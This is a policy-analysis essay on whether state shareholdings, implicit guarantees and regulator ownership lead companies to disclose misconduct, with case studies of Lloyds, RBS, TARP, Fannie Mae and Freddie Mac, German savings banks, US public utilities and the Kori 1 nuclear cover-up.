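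The Financial Services Authority (FSA) and, from 2013, its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), were responsible for looking for misconduct. This arrangement is close to the separation of owner and regulator that the OECD recommends. As a result, UKFI, the state's shareholder, had no inspectors and no particular duty to find out whether a bank was mistreating its customers. It could ask questions, as any large investor could.

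UKFI even had a reason to avoid hearing some kinds of bad news. Securities law generally forbids trading on inside information, meaning unpublished facts that would move the share price. A shareholder that learns of a serious hidden fraud therefore can't sell until the company publishes the news or the news stops mattering, which is a real drawback for an investor whose purpose is to sell. Fund managers often ask companies not to tell them such things without warning, and a government planning to sell several billion pounds of shares has at least as much reason to be careful.

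The law lets a company tell a state shareholder first under some conditions. In the United States, Regulation Fair Disclosure, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, bars companies from giving material information selectively to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, unless the recipient expressly agrees to keep it confidential. The British rules in force when UKFI began its work listed government departments and major shareholders among those a company might be justified in telling before the market, also on condition of confidentiality. So if the brake maker's recall were large enough to move the share price, its chief executive could lawfully warn the ministry in private, but the ministry would then have to keep the warning confidential and could not sell its shares.

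Rules on disclosing price-sensitive information hardly apply to a safety fault that would cost the company too little to affect its share price. The company may report such a fault to the ministry that holds the state's shares and to nobody else. A contract can require such reports, but the US government's stake in Intel came without special information rights.

### Lloyds and the Reading fraud

The fraud at the centre of the Lloyds case began before the state owned any of the bank. HBOS, which Lloyds took over in January 2009, had an office in Reading that dealt with business customers in financial trouble. A manager there took bribes to send customers to a consultancy, whose owners loaded the businesses with debt and fees and stripped some of their assets. In 2017 a court sentenced six people to a total of more than 47 years in prison.

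HBOS's banking arm, Bank of Scotland, knew by May 2007 that the manager had been lending far beyond his authority and that this had caused it large losses. It didn't give the FSA a full account of its suspicions until July 2009. The FCA fined the bank £45.5 million for that delay, but not until 2019, partly because the regulator had suspended its own investigation during the criminal one.

HBOS was wholly private for about 20 of those 26 months, so a state shareholder can't explain most of the silence. The government became the largest shareholder in the same month that Lloyds took control of HBOS, and the full account arrived six months later. New managers have good reason to report what their predecessors did, so we can't tell from this case whether the disclosure came from the state's stake or the change of management.

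The FCA found no evidence that anybody at the bank had properly considered whether to tell the regulator, so the bank's silence doesn't look much like the calculation in the last section's model either. A heavier penalty works only on managers who are thinking about penalties. Someone whose job was to ask "have we reported this?" might have achieved more, and a shareholder with a director on the board could reasonably insist on such a role.

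In 2013 Sally Masterton, a senior risk officer at Lloyds, gave a harsher account of the affair in an internal report called "Project Lord Turnbull". She alleged that senior people at HBOS had known about the fraud and concealed it, including from investors. The government still held about a third of Lloyds at the end of that year and had just begun to sell its shares. Lloyds treated the report as her own view and disputed its conclusions. Masterton left the bank, and Lloyds later apologized for its treatment of her and agreed to pay compensation.

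The FCA and the police both had the report well before the public did. Taxpayers learned of the allegations only in 2018, when an informal group of members of Parliament, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Fair Business Banking, published the report. The government had sold its last Lloyds shares about a year earlier. It is unclear whether UKFI ever saw the report. Either it spent four years as the largest shareholder without seeing one of the most damaging documents in the bank, or it saw the report and didn't tell the public.

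### RBS and the report on its restructuring unit

RBS is a harder case for the view that state shareholders are watchful, because the state was the majority owner while the misconduct took place. The bank's Global Restructuring Group handled business customers in difficulty, and many of them complained that it had pushed them towards ruin for the bank's profit. The first prominent public accusation came in November 2013 from Lawrence Tomlinson, a businessman who was advising the government's business department, which held none of the shares. He had gathered the complaints from customers, not from the bank's board.

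The FCA then appointed the consultancy Promontory to investigate the unit's conduct between 2008 and 2013. Promontory finished in September 2016 and found that inappropriate treatment of customers had been widespread. The FCA published summaries but held back the full report, citing legal limits on what it could disclose. The House of Commons Treasury Committee published the full report in February 2018, when the government still owned around 70 percent of the bank.

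Even a parliamentary committee had trouble getting accurate answers from RBS when the public owned most of it. In 2014 two RBS executives told the Treasury Committee that the bank's restructuring unit was not a profit centre, and the bank later had to correct them. Accountability to Parliament didn't make these managers more careful, even if it makes state shareholders more demanding.

Parliament did make both reports public, but this is only a weak point in favour of state ownership, because MPs' powers didn't come from the shares. The Treasury Committee can also summon the chief executive of a private bank, and in 2012 it questioned the head of Barclays, which had taken no government capital. State ownership probably did make MPs more interested.

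### What an inspector could find out

In the United States, Congress assigned oversight to someone other than the shareholder. The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) of 2008 let the Treasury buy shares in hundreds of banks, mostly preferred shares with few voting rights. The same law created a special inspector general who could audit the programme, issue subpoenas and investigate crimes, and who had to report to Congress every quarter. What the inspector general learned therefore became public by default, while UKFI's information stayed private unless somebody decided to release it.

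The Treasury and its inspector general disagreed early on about how much to ask the banks. Neil Barofsky, the first to hold the post, wanted the Treasury to make banks report how they used the money. The Treasury resisted, arguing that money is interchangeable, so a bank that receives $100 million and lends $100 million might have made the same loans without it. Barofsky's office wrote to the banks itself in early 2009. Of 364 recipients, 360 answered. Most described the effect on their lending, and many said they had kept some of the money as a cushion against losses.

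The Treasury had a point that such answers are limited evidence. The banks described their own conduct, the inspector general did not check most of what they said, and nobody could observe what they would have done without the money. But the exercise showed that the banks could answer a question that the Treasury, their new shareholder, had been reluctant to ask.

Subpoenas and criminal investigations uncovered more than letters did. Colonial Bank, in Alabama, applied for $553 million of TARP money while a large part of its mortgage assets was worthless or didn't exist. Executives at its biggest mortgage customer, Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, had been running a fraud with help from inside the bank since 2002. The inspector general's office joined other agencies in investigating, and the government discovered the fraud as a suspicious potential funder, before it owned any shares in the bank. The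 Treasury never paid out, and in 2011 a jury convicted the mortgage company's chairman.

This kind of inspector has limits. The TARP inspector general was responsible for a rescue programme, not for bank conduct in general, and needed a lead before it could investigate a particular bank. Financial fraud also leaves records that an accountant can follow for years afterwards, whereas finding a valve that nobody has tested in the cold would require engineers and equipment to test it at low temperatures.

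### The same misconduct under different owners

The manipulation of Libor, an interest rate that banks set by submitting estimates of their own borrowing costs, allows a rough comparison between state-owned and private banks. Barclays, which stayed wholly private, paid about £290 million to British and American authorities in 2012. RBS paid about £390 million the following year, for misconduct that continued into 2010, long after the state had become its majority owner. Lloyds settled in 2014. Its staff had also manipulated another rate in 2008 and 2009, while the state was becoming its largest shareholder, to reduce the fees it paid to the Bank of England for emergency support.

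Barclays was dishonest under private ownership, and HBOS was private when it kept quiet about Reading. It would be unfair to blame state ownership for behaviour common across the industry. But the comparison doesn't support the view that a state shareholder provides early warning either. Regulators uncovered the manipulation at all three banks, with help from the banks' own internal inquiries once the authorities had begun asking. Regulators and the public don't appear to have learned of it any sooner at the two banks where the state held stakes, one of 43 percent and the other of more than 80 percent.

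## Implicit guarantees: mortgage agencies and German public banks

The British government's shares in the banks it rescued do not seem to have led to earlier warnings of misconduct. Like outside shareholders, lenders want to know about a company's problems, because they may not be repaid if it fails. They have less reason to look for problems if they expect the government to rescue the company.

### Why lenders stop asking

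Suppose the brake maker wants to borrow $100 million for a year. A lender thinks the company has a 2 percent chance of failing, in which case the lender would get half its money back. The lender's expected loss is $1 million, so it charges one percentage point more than it would charge the government. It might also pay an accountant and an engineer $200,000 to go through the company's warranty claims.

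Suppose the lender believes there is a 90% chance that the government would repay the company's debts if it failed. The expected loss falls to $100,000, so the lender can charge a tenth of a percentage point instead of a whole one. The examination would then cost more than the entire expected loss it might prevent.

If the lender had examined the company, it might have found that claims for sticking valves had tripled. It would then have charged more or refused the loan, and other investors might have wondered why, even if the lender had told nobody what it found. Without the examination, the interest rate stays low and looks reassuring, so investors miss the warning even if nobody conceals anything.

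Lenders look only for trouble that could stop a company from repaying, so they are unlikely to find a fault that is dangerous but cheap to fix. The evidence below is about hidden losses and risky loans, which lenders should be best at finding.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American mortgages from the banks that make them. They bundle most of these mortgages into securities, which they guarantee against default, and keep the rest. Fannie Mae began as a federal agency in 1938 and became a shareholder-owned company in 1968. Congress chartered Freddie Mac in 1970. By the 1990s private investors owned all the shares in both companies.

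*The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* (Passmore 2005) reports that most buyers of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac debt believed the government stood behind it, although each prospectus stated that it did not and the Treasury Secretary told Congress in 2003 that there was no guarantee. Investors gave more weight to the companies' privileges. Both had a line of credit at the Treasury and used the Federal Reserve as their fiscal agent. They paid no state or local income tax, and banks could hold their securities under looser rules than usual. The government also set them targets for financing housing, which made them look like instruments of public policy. Their size also supported the belief. In the early 2000s they had about $1.4 trillion of debt in total, and other investors held $1.6 trillion of securities they had guaranteed.

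Economists estimated the value of this belief by comparing interest rates. *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* (Lucas and Torregrosa 2004), written for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), compared the rates the agencies paid with those paid by financial firms with comparable credit ratings. The agencies normally paid about 0.41 percentage points less on their debt, which saved them $4.1 million a year on every billion dollars borrowed. The savings over the expected life of all debt and mortgage securities issued in 2003, plus the value of tax and fee exemptions, came to $23 billion. Part of this went to the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of lenders with similar privileges. The total doubled to $46 billion if the agencies were assumed to replace that year's new debt whenever it matured.

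American Banker's *Comment* on an earlier CBO estimate objected that most of the comparison banks had single-A ratings, whereas the agencies would have earned AA-minus on their own. Part of the gap in borrowing rates would then reflect sounder finances rather than an expected rescue. But Passmore compared the agencies with firms rated AA and AAA and still found an advantage of about 0.4 percentage points, so sounder finances don't explain much of it. Passmore also estimated that the implicit subsidy accounted for between 44 and 89 percent of the two companies' stock market value. Even at the low end, much of the value of the owners' shares depended on politicians' goodwill.

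One of the privileges, an exemption from registering securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), directly affected what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to disclose. Most companies that sell securities to the American public must register them, follow the SEC's rules on what to reveal and answer its staff's questions. Lucas and Torregrosa estimate that the exemption saved Fannie Mae $144 million in 2003 in fees alone. Fannie Mae told the public that its disclosures met or exceeded the SEC's requirements, but it had no legal duty to meet them. In 2002 it agreed to register its shares. Freddie Mac didn't register its shares until 2008, and both companies' debt and mortgage securities remained exempt.

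### Two sets of false accounts

Freddie Mac's problems came out first. In 2002 it replaced its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which was collapsing after the Enron scandal. The new auditor questioned the old accounts, and in January 2003 Freddie Mac announced that it would have to restate them. It had understated its profits by about $5 billion.

Freddie Mac's managers wanted profits to look steady, so they held some back to report in leaner years. This also made the company look safer than it was. Hiding profits was odd, since in the theory of voluntary disclosure companies conceal bad news and publish good news.

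The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which regulated both companies, had missed the problem. It then examined Fannie Mae and found that its managers had also been smoothing profits, though on balance they had overstated them. According to OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006), falling interest rates produced $440 million of unexpected costs in 1998, enough to wipe out the executives' bonuses. The company recorded only $240 million of these costs, over the objections of its auditor, KPMG. It also brought forward a favourable tax adjustment that managers had planned to save for 1999. They had avoided mentioning it to KPMG in case the auditor made them record it sooner. A last transfer from a reserve took earnings to $3.23 a share, exactly what the executives needed for the maximum bonus.

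OFHEO estimated in 2006 that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion. When the company published its restated accounts that December, it reduced its past earnings by $6.3 billion.

Some employees had noticed the accounting problems. In September 2003 Michelle Skinner, a former director of securities accounting, told the chief operating officer that parts of a law firm's report on Freddie Mac sounded familiar. The head of internal audit agreed with most of her concerns. The company's general counsel then wrote in a draft reply that the accounting was proper, and nobody took the matter to the board's audit committee.

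Lenders probably wouldn't have caught any of this even without the implicit guarantee. Enron and WorldCom, which had no such guarantee, falsified their accounts in the same years, and their lenders didn't catch them either. A new auditor exposed Freddie Mac, and a regulator exposed Fannie Mae with help from an employee's allegations. In the earlier model, a guarantee would make the company hide a failure only if lenders' inattention halved the chance of discovery, which is unlikely if lenders rarely uncover false accounts anyway.

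The guarantee mattered much more after the news came out. Enron went bankrupt within seven weeks of announcing its first large losses because nobody would lend to it. Freddie Mac had still not released its 2003 accounts in April 2004, but it had kept selling debt throughout. Lucas and Torregrosa valued its savings on that year's new debt at $3.9 billion, slightly more than the year before. They assumed the usual interest rate advantage rather than measuring it again, so the figure doesn't prove that investors were unconcerned, but it does show that a company without current accounts could still borrow on a vast scale. Fannie Mae later kept borrowing through about three years without up-to-date accounts.

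Fannie Mae's managers could lose pay by disclosing bad news, even though the expected rescue protected the company's lenders and made such news easy for the company to survive. Its chief executive, Franklin Raines, received more than $90 million from 1998 to 2003, of which over $52 million depended directly on hitting targets for earnings per share.

### The campaign against the regulator

The guarantee may have done more harm through politics than through lenders' inattention. Cheap borrowing made Fannie Mae very profitable, and according to OFHEO, the company's managers spent steadily growing sums on influencing laws and regulations. They had a strong reason to do so, since Congress had granted the company's privileges and could take them away.

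Congress created OFHEO in 1992 under a law that Fannie Mae had helped to weaken. Unlike the main bank regulators, which can fund themselves, OFHEO had to ask Congress for its budget every year. Fannie Mae lobbied to keep this arrangement and to keep the budget small. According to OFHEO, Fannie Mae aimed to make the agency so dependent on it for information and expertise that the company would in effect regulate itself.

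After the special examination began, Fannie Mae's lobbyists targeted OFHEO itself. In 2004, according to the magazine CFO (2006), Senator Kit Bond twice asked the housing department's inspector general to investigate OFHEO, which was part of the department. OFHEO found a nearly identical draft of the second request on Fannie Mae's computers, and the company's chief lobbyist admitted under oath that Fannie Mae had instigated the request. Executives hoped that the resulting report would discredit OFHEO's findings. The confidential report appeared on a congressional website for an hour, and the company copied it and passed it to analysts. The lobbyists also sought a clause in a spending bill that would withhold $10 million from OFHEO until it had a new director.

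OFHEO was not a neutral source on a campaign against itself, but it relied heavily on the company's own emails and its lobbyist's testimony. The campaign eventually failed. OFHEO published its first findings in September 2004, the SEC told Fannie Mae to restate its accounts that December, and Raines left. In 2006, OFHEO announced that the company had agreed to pay $400 million in penalties.

All this happened while the government owned no shares in Fannie Mae. Politicians had reason to protect the company anyway, because it financed their constituents' houses without appearing in the federal budget. Daniel Mudd, the chief operating officer, who later succeeded Raines, wrote in 2004 that the company had been able to get "rules that worked for us". A state shareholding might have made such rules even easier to get, but the company didn't need one.

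### After the government took control

In July 2008, with house prices falling, OFHEO's director still described both companies as adequately capitalized. Congress replaced OFHEO with a stronger regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), at the end of that month. In September the new agency put both companies into conservatorship, taking over the powers of their directors and shareholders.

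The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, and later more, to keep its assets from falling below its debts. In return it received $1 billion of senior preferred shares in each, ranking ahead of all other shares, and warrants to buy 79.9 percent of the common shares for a nominal price. The companies eventually drew about $190 billion. The old shareholders lost nearly everything, but holders of the companies' ordinary debt got every payment on time, as lenders who had ignored the warnings in the prospectuses had expected.

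Before the takeover, registering with the SEC improved Fannie Mae's disclosure less than hoped. In 2011 the SEC accused six former executives of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac of greatly understating the companies' exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) between 2006 and 2008. Fannie Mae was registered throughout that period. The cases ended in modest settlements, so no court decided whether the executives had misled investors.

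The companies disclosed their losses quickly after the takeover. For the third quarter of 2008, Fannie Mae reported a loss of $29 billion and Freddie Mac one of about $25 billion. New managers like to blame their predecessors for losses, and the terms of the rescue gave them another reason to disclose losses, at least those that had already occurred. The Treasury paid only when a company's debts exceeded its assets, so a company in trouble had to record its losses to get the money.

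Both companies now publish quarterly accounts under SEC rules. Fannie Mae (2026) reported net income of $4.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and its executives warned at the same time that more borrowers would fall behind on their payments (Once, 2026). This is better than the years without accounts, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to the government's stake, because registration, new managers and stricter accounting laws all came in the same decade.

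Conservatorship also gives the FHFA a conflict of interest, because it both supervises the companies and controls them. In March 2025 its director, Bill Pulte, made himself chairman of both boards. If Fannie Mae hid a loss today, the FHFA would have to penalise a company under its own management. The SEC is therefore more important as an outside check than it was when the companies were private.

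The arrangement looks likely to last. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to deal with the ownership structure in the next year or the year after (Mueller 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By November the push to privatize Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had collapsed, according to Pascus (2026, *How the push to privatization fell apart*). CBO's *Accounting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the Federal Budget* treats both companies as effectively part of the government. Their recent record is therefore evidence about state control and may not apply to a 10 percent stake.

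### German savings banks lose their guarantee

In the American case, the effects of the privileges are hard to separate from those of the companies' size and the housing boom. The effect of a guarantee is easier to isolate in Germany, because the savings banks there lost one while their ownership stayed the same.

Germany had about 450 of these banks, each owned by local government and lending mainly to households and small firms in its own area. Until 2001 public guarantees covered their debts by law. Private banks complained that this was unfair competition, and in July 2001 the European Union required Germany to end the arrangement. Debts issued before 18 July 2001 stayed guaranteed. Debts issued between then and July 2005 were guaranteed only if they fell due by the end of 2015, and debts issued after that had no guarantee.

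In theory, removing a bank's guarantee could make the bank more cautious or more reckless. Lenders who can lose money should watch it more closely and charge more for risk, which would encourage caution. But a guarantee also lets a bank borrow cheaply, and losing that benefit would leave it with less reason to avoid failure.

Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, found that German savings banks became more cautious after losing their public guarantee. According to their 2012 draft, they used the accounts of nearly 88,000 of the banks' business customers from 1996 to 2006. From each customer's profits, sales, reserves and debts, they calculated a score that predicts how likely the firm is to fail, with higher scores meaning safer firms. They used these scores instead of the banks' own credit ratings because a bank might have changed how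 it rated customers once the guarantee had gone.

After 2001 the average borrower's score was 7.7 percent higher, allowing for local economic conditions, and the average loan was 17.5 percent smaller. The banks dropped some risky customers, but most of the improvement came from choosing new ones more carefully. They also charged the remaining borrowers more, even though those borrowers were safer. The 2012 draft of *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking* reports an increase of 0.88 percentage points and another version reports 0.46, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

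The savings banks might have become more cautious anyway, because Germany went into recession soon afterwards. Gropp and colleagues therefore compared them with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. They had no data on those banks' customers, so they used each bank's capital and the stability of its profits to measure how far it was from insolvency. The savings banks moved further from insolvency while the other banks moved closer to it, and by the end the two groups looked similar. The result held when they matched each savings bank with the four most similar of the other banks.

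They also found that the savings banks with the riskiest borrowers before 2001 changed the most. This is consistent with the guarantee having encouraged risk, although extreme groups often move back towards the average anyway.

The evidence on lenders' scrutiny is thinner. In the twelve weeks after the decision, the average interest premium on savings banks' bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while the premium on other banks' bonds barely changed. Gropp and colleagues take this as a sign that investors saw a greater risk of default. But the bonds were trading before the decision, so they should have kept their guarantee until they matured. Investors may have worried about how reliable the guarantee still was or how easily they could sell the bonds.

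The savings banks also came to rely more on customer deposits, which rose from 60 to 62.8 percent of their assets, while riskier kinds of debt fell by 3.8 percentage points to 32 percent. Other banks' funding hardly changed. Gropp and colleagues see this as a response to market discipline, and it may well have been. However, deposit insurance still protected the depositors, so they had little reason to ask questions, whereas the lenders they partly replaced had been starting to pay attention.

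The savings banks' mutual support funds provide better evidence of increased scrutiny. Each bank pays into these funds so that the group can help any member in trouble. In 2003, prompted by the loss of the guarantee, the savings banks agreed to base contributions on each bank's risk. Because they would now have to pay for other members' hidden losses, which taxpayers used to cover, they also gave the funds the right to demand details of a bank's exposures, meet its managers and impose a restructuring.

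The study shows that the guarantee encouraged risky lending by the savings banks and that public ownership alone did not sustain it. The same local governments owned the banks before and after the guarantee ended. Nobody measured whether the banks disclosed more bad news afterward.

The outcome was less encouraging at the Landesbanken, the much larger regional banks that German states and savings banks own together. Hainz, of the ifo Institute, describes how they too lost their guarantees, and how their credit ratings then fell and their borrowing costs rose. But the rescues continued even without the legal guarantee. In 2007 Sachsen LB, which the state of Saxony partly owned, nearly collapsed because funds it ran from Dublin had bought American mortgage securities and could no longer finance them. Other public banks lent it €17.3 billion, and Saxony later guaranteed up to €2.75 billion of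 losses.

### Do government shares make borrowing cheaper?

If state share ownership alone created a guarantee, companies with a state shareholder should borrow more cheaply than similar companies without one. The evidence is mixed and depends on timing.

Borisova and Megginson (2011), in *Does Government Ownership Affect the Cost of Debt?*, studied companies that governments had wholly or partly privatized. For each percentage point of shares the government gave up, the interest premium rose by an average of 0.0075 percentage points. At that rate, selling a 10 percent stake would raise a company's borrowing costs by 0.075 points, or $750,000 a year on a debt of $1 billion. The mortgage agencies' advantage was more than five times as large, even though the state owned no shares in them.

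Even this small effect isn't linear, since fully privatized companies paid less to borrow than partly privatized ones. Borisova and Megginson attribute the difference to the cost of a drawn-out privatization. Lenders may dislike not knowing who will control the company in five years. If the government keeps a small stake, the company could face the uncertainty of state involvement with very little of the protection.

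*Government ownership and the cost of debt* (Borisova, Fotak and colleagues, 2015), a broader study of bonds from 43 countries between 1991 and 2010, found instead that companies with government shareholders generally paid more to borrow. Lenders probably expected the government to push these companies into unprofitable investments, such as keeping a plant open in a marginal constituency. During financial crises, and for companies more likely to get into distress, government ownership was associated with cheaper debt. In those cases, lenders seem to have cared more about a possible rescue than about bad investments.

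Results from China fit the second half of this pattern. Shailer and Wang's *Government ownership and the cost of debt for Chinese listed corporations* found that government-controlled companies borrowed more cheaply than private ones, and that the benefit was greatest for companies in financial distress. The study covers controlling stakes in a country where the state also owns the biggest banks, so the same government often controls both the lender and the shareholder.

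This suggests that lenders to a healthy company with a state shareholder have, if anything, more reason than usual to watch it. But if the company weakens, lenders begin to count on the state at the same time as hidden losses tend to be largest and managers most tempted to conceal them.

### Ownership, charter and size

Some of the cases involve state ownership but no guarantee, and others the reverse, so comparing them helps to separate the possible sources of a guarantee.

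| Case | State's shares | Special legal status | Size | Lenders' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008 | None | Federal charter | Enormous | Lent at about 0.4 points below the rate for comparable firms |
| Lehman Brothers before 2008 | None | None | Very large | Lent at private rates and lost heavily |
| German savings banks before 2001 | Owned by local government | Legal guarantee | Mostly small | Relied on the guarantee |
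| German savings banks after 2005 | Owned by local government | None for new debt | Mostly small | Probably watched more closely |
| Listed companies with government shareholders | Some or most | Varies | Varies | Charged more in normal times and less in crises |

A company's size alone doesn't reliably predict whether the government will rescue it. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion of assets, went bankrupt eight days after the government took over the mortgage agencies. The next day the government rescued the insurer AIG, which, like Lehman, had no federal charter and no state shareholder. Investors in a very large company can hope for a rescue, but before September 2008 they couldn't have known which of these two companies would get one.

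A charter seems to matter more than size or ownership. The student loan company Sallie Mae once had a federal charter much like Fannie Mae's, which it gave up by the end of 2004. During the transition, debt from its chartered subsidiary had top ratings, but the parent company's own debt was rated only single A. Both were part of the same business, so neither size nor ownership can explain the difference.

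The mortgage agencies show that a guarantee can be powerful even when the state owns no shares, and the savings banks show that lenders and fellow banks can still worry about a bank with public owners. A state shareholding probably makes a rescue more likely in a crisis, especially if the company is already large or has some other tie to the state. So whether investors would treat a state's stake in an AI developer as a sign of a likely rescue depends on much more than the size of the stake.

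A government also cannot easily prevent investors from believing that it will back a company's debt by denying it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told investors in their prospectuses that the government did not back their debt, but investors kept lending to them at nearly the government's own borrowing rate.

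## Lenient enforcement: utilities regulated by their owner

A regulator can fine a company or shut it down, but both threats may be much weaker when a government owns the company. American power plants, hospitals and waterworks are a good place to measure the difference, because public bodies and private firms run them under the same rules.

### Why fines work poorly on public bodies

Suppose a city owns its waterworks and a national regulator fines it $1 million for not testing the water. The waterworks has no investors to bear the loss, so the people who drank the untested water pay the fine through their water bills or city taxes, and the money moves from one part of government to another. The regulator also can't realistically threaten to close the waterworks if the city has no other supply. Teodoro and Konisky (2015) add in a policy brief, *Environmental Regulation*, that the US Environmental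 Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly put the Navy out of business for polluting.

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) turn these observations into a theory in which a utility's manager compares the cost of obeying a rule with the expected cost of breaking it. A new filter costs public and private utilities the same, but a private utility can usually recover the money from its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise water rates or approve the spending. A public manager also risks less by breaking the rule, because a public utility has no share price to fall and has a better chance of escaping a penalty by appealing to the courts or to politicians. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

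The regulator also weighs the drawbacks of punishing a violation against those of tolerating it. Dirty water does the same harm whoever supplies it, so tolerating a violation is equally bad for the regulator whether the supplier is public or private. But punishing a public body has more drawbacks, because the regulator may depend on its services, sympathise with its managers as fellow public servants, or expect the legislature to overturn the penalty. On this theory, public bodies break the rules more often and receive fewer severe penalties, even if ministers never intervene.

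The theory assumes that the regulator already knows about every violation, so it doesn't directly explain why a public body would hide one. As in the earlier model, leniency encourages silence only if confessing has bad consequences beyond the penalty. For a public manager, these might include a ruined career.

### Thousands of plants, hospitals and waterworks

Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities. All the water utilities served at least 10,000 people.

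A simple comparison of public and private facilities would be misleading, because a public hospital may serve a poorer area or occupy an older building. Konisky and Teodoro therefore adjusted for each facility's past violations and enforcement record, the state, the year, and local income, poverty, unemployment and racial composition. For power plants and hospitals, they also adjusted for inspections and whether the facility was a major source of pollution. For waterworks, they added the number of people served, the age of the system, and whether the water came from the ground or from another supplier.

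| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean air violation | 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after a clean air violation | 1 percent less likely | No |
| Fine after a clean air violation | 20 percent less likely | Yes |
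| Drinking water health violations | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29 percent more | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking water violation | 3 percent less likely | No |

Monitoring violations are the closest measure of disclosure. A utility commits one when it takes too few samples, analyses them badly, reports a problem late or doesn't tell the public what it should. It commits a health violation when its water contains too much of a contaminant or it fails to treat the water properly. Public utilities committed 0.18 more monitoring violations a year than similar private ones, or roughly one more every five or six years, but only 0.02 more health violations a year. In percentage terms, the gap was about twice as large for monitoring violations as for health violations.

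Konisky and Teodoro think monitoring violations are a better indicator than health violations of how ownership affects compliance, because a utility can't always control the quality of its source water but can control its paperwork. Still, a utility may miss samples because its laboratory is short-staffed rather than because a manager is dishonest, and the record would look the same either way. Missing samples can also hide health violations, since contamination goes unrecorded when the water isn't tested, so the public utilities' health record may be somewhat worse than it looks.

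The evidence of lenient enforcement is weaker than the evidence of extra violations. Only the difference in fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro reply that significance matters less here because their data include almost every facility, but gaps of 1 and 3 percent would be small even if they were certain. The study also doesn't separate violators who reported themselves from those whom inspectors caught, a distinction needed to predict disclosure. In the earlier model, the company would still report if both penalties were a fifth lower.

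When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reports under the Clean Air Act, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. In an earlier study of waterworks (2008), Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that the study's own figures show several differences.

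Konisky attributed the extra violations mainly to the difficulty of raising money, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*. Public managers must go through politicians to pay for improvements, and residents who object to higher bills can vote against those politicians. This explanation is less sinister than officials protecting each other, and it suggests that funding would help a city that can't afford a laboratory more than a larger fine would.

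Konisky also warned against reading the study as a simple case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. He suggested stronger incentives and more help for public bodies could also work. The policy brief does list privatisation as a possible response, along with subsidies for compliance, stronger political leadership in the regulated agencies, and different incentives for regulators.

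Most of these facilities have different governments as owner and regulator. Cities and other local bodies own the great majority of the public waterworks, while the EPA and state agencies enforce the law. The study therefore shows how one government treats another. A government that regulates a company whose shares it holds also has a financial conflict of interest, which these data can't measure.

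### Kori 1: twelve minutes without power

On 9 February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea was shut down for refuelling when a mistake during a test cut off its outside electricity. One emergency diesel generator was out of service for maintenance, and the other failed to start. Laka, a nuclear archive, records that the blackout lasted 12 minutes and rates it at level 2 on the international scale of nuclear events, which runs up to 7. Nuclear fuel gives off heat even after a reactor stops, so a much longer blackout could have been disastrous. During this one, the cooling water warmed from 36.9°C to 58.3°C, according to Takano.

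The regulator did not learn about a power glitch at a South Korean nuclear plant until more than a month later. *Korean nuclear plant systematically covered up power glitch* reports that the plant chief ordered the cover-up shortly before he was due to move to head office. The plant's operator, Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, belongs to KEPCO, a listed electricity company in which the South Korean state holds a narrow majority of the shares.

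Lenient enforcement doesn't explain this silence very well, judging by what followed. The regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, published its findings within days. The plant chief lost his job and the company faced prosecution, according to World Nuclear News' *Safety culture questions after loss of power at Kori 1*. The head of the company resigned in April. But South Korea had set up the commission as a separate regulator only the previous October, so the plant chief may have expected more lenient treatment than he got.

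According to World Nuclear News' *Power shortage prompts Kori 1 restart*, the commission thought that pressure to keep a perfectly clean operating record had also contributed to the decision not to report. A private company can easily create the same pressure by promoting managers whose plants have no incidents. An owner who wants to hear about blackouts has to make sure that managers can report them without losing a promotion, and the state's majority stake evidently hadn't achieved that.

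A regulator can't easily threaten to close a reactor, because a country short of electricity will find it hard to keep one shut as a punishment, whether or not the state owns it. At Kori 1, the company invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to review the plant in June, and by August the reactor was running again during a power shortage. The minister responsible for energy denied that the government had rushed the restart, and he may well have been right when he said it could have restarted the reactor a month earlier.

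### TEPCO under private ownership

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) hid safety problems both before and after the state took control in 2012. Its regulator was already very accommodating when the company was private, which suggests that state ownership is not the main cause of lenient enforcement.

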